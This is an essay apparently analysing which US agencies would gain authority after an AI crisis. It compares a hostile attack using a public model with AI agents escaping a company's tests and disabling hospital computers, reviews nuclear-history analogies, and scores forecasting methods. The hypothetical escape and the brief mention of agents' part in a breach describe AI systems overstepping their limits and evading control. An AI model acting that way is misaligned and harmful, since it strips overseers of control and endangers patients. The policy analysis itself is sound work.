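According to Axios, AI companies plan for two kinds of crisis. Someone could find a destructive use for a model that is already public, or agents could escape from a company's own tests. Washington would probably respond to the two very differently.

If a hostile group used a downloaded model to cut off electricity in several states for a week, the FBI, the NSA and CISA would respond first, because they already find attackers and protect networks. They would probably ask for more access to the records of AI and cloud companies, and Congress might agree quickly, as it did with the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after 9/11. The agencies would treat AI companies as partners as much as suspects, since many security specialists believe that defending against hostile AI requires AI. The security agencies would gain the most power, perhaps under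 a new coordinator. An independent regulator of AI developers would do little about a model that the group already had.

Suppose that agents escape from a test at an American company and disable hospital computers for several days, without killing anyone. The company says it has contained the problem, then has to retract the statement. At Three Mile Island, a spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown" shortly before the NRC said one was possible, and the *Lessons* post argues that such reversals made the public more fearful. The president would probably appoint a commission. AI has no equivalent of the NRC to reform, so the commission would have to choose an agency to oversee the technology. The Commerce Department would have a strong claim because it houses the government's main AI testing center. AI companies would have a strong incentive to found an inspection body before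 Congress imposed something stricter.

Some of the differences would thus affect the two cases differently. Easy copying would strengthen the FBI's claim after the attack but hardly matter after the accident. The companies' expertise would make them useful allies after the attack, but after the accident it would look like a reason not to trust them to judge themselves.

In the first days, officials might not know whether they faced an accident or an attack. A hospital outage caused by escaped AI agents would look like a hostile attack until somebody traced it, and OpenAI apparently took about a week to learn of its own agents' part in a much smaller breach. Security agencies would be in charge until the cause was known, and they might keep the lead even after investigators found that it was an accident.

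### Research on the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering early control of the technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and domestic safety. The works generally agree on how AI differs from nuclear technology. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead it, outsiders find it hard to verify, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

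Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows which ideas have failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, governments seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. This is a good defense of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it isn't enough to support a forecast, because a proposal can be worth studying even if it is unlikely to be adopted.

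The works on domestic safety are the most recent and the most optimistic. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents. They describe what a good system would look like, but after a disaster, power may simply go to whichever office was ready first.

Other writers use nuclear history as a warning about public opinion. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) says that most Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It also cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge makes a similar point with the Hindenburg, whose crash ended interest in airships.

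Public opinion did change, though polls differ on how much. Its link to the slowdown in nuclear construction is weaker, since the *Lessons* post attributes much and perhaps all of the American slowdown to economic trends and earlier regulation. Airships are also a poor guide, because few people depended on them, whereas much of the economy already depends on spending on AI. A backlash would therefore be more likely to bring controls than to end the technology, and it would not by itself determine who ran those controls.

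### Whether to drop the past cases

A skeptic could argue that these differences make the past cases useless. Every existing agency that gained from a disaster already had authority that no agency has over frontier AI. Without those eight cases, only three new executive-branch bodies and two cases of no lasting change remain, which is too few to draw conclusions from. The law has also changed, since Congress can probably no longer protect regulators from dismissal. And people tend to choose the precedent they know, so a count of 13 disasters may only make such choices look scientific. Easterly, who worked in counterterrorism, compares AI to September 11, while an adviser to INPO compares it to Three Mile Island.

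This is a serious objection, but a forecaster who discards the cases will still have some precedent in mind, probably a famous one. No one appears to have published a comparison of ways to forecast which agency gains power after a disaster, but the 13 cases allow a rough test. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). With five possible outcomes, scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

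The first forecaster predicts each disaster from the other 12, giving each outcome a probability of (k+1)/(n+5), where k is the number of those n disasters that had that outcome. The second gives each outcome 20%. The third is based on September 11 and gives a new executive-branch body 70%, with the rest divided equally among the other outcomes.

| Forecaster | Average score | Score if Enron and Katrina are reclassified |
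|---|---|---|
| Counts the other 12 disasters | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Relies on September 11 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Lower scores are better. The last column treats Enron as having produced a new independent regulator and Katrina as having produced no lasting change. Even with these doubtful classifications, counting does slightly better than guessing and much better than relying on one memorable case. The test can't show that AI will follow the same pattern, and a careful expert on Washington might beat all three forecasters.
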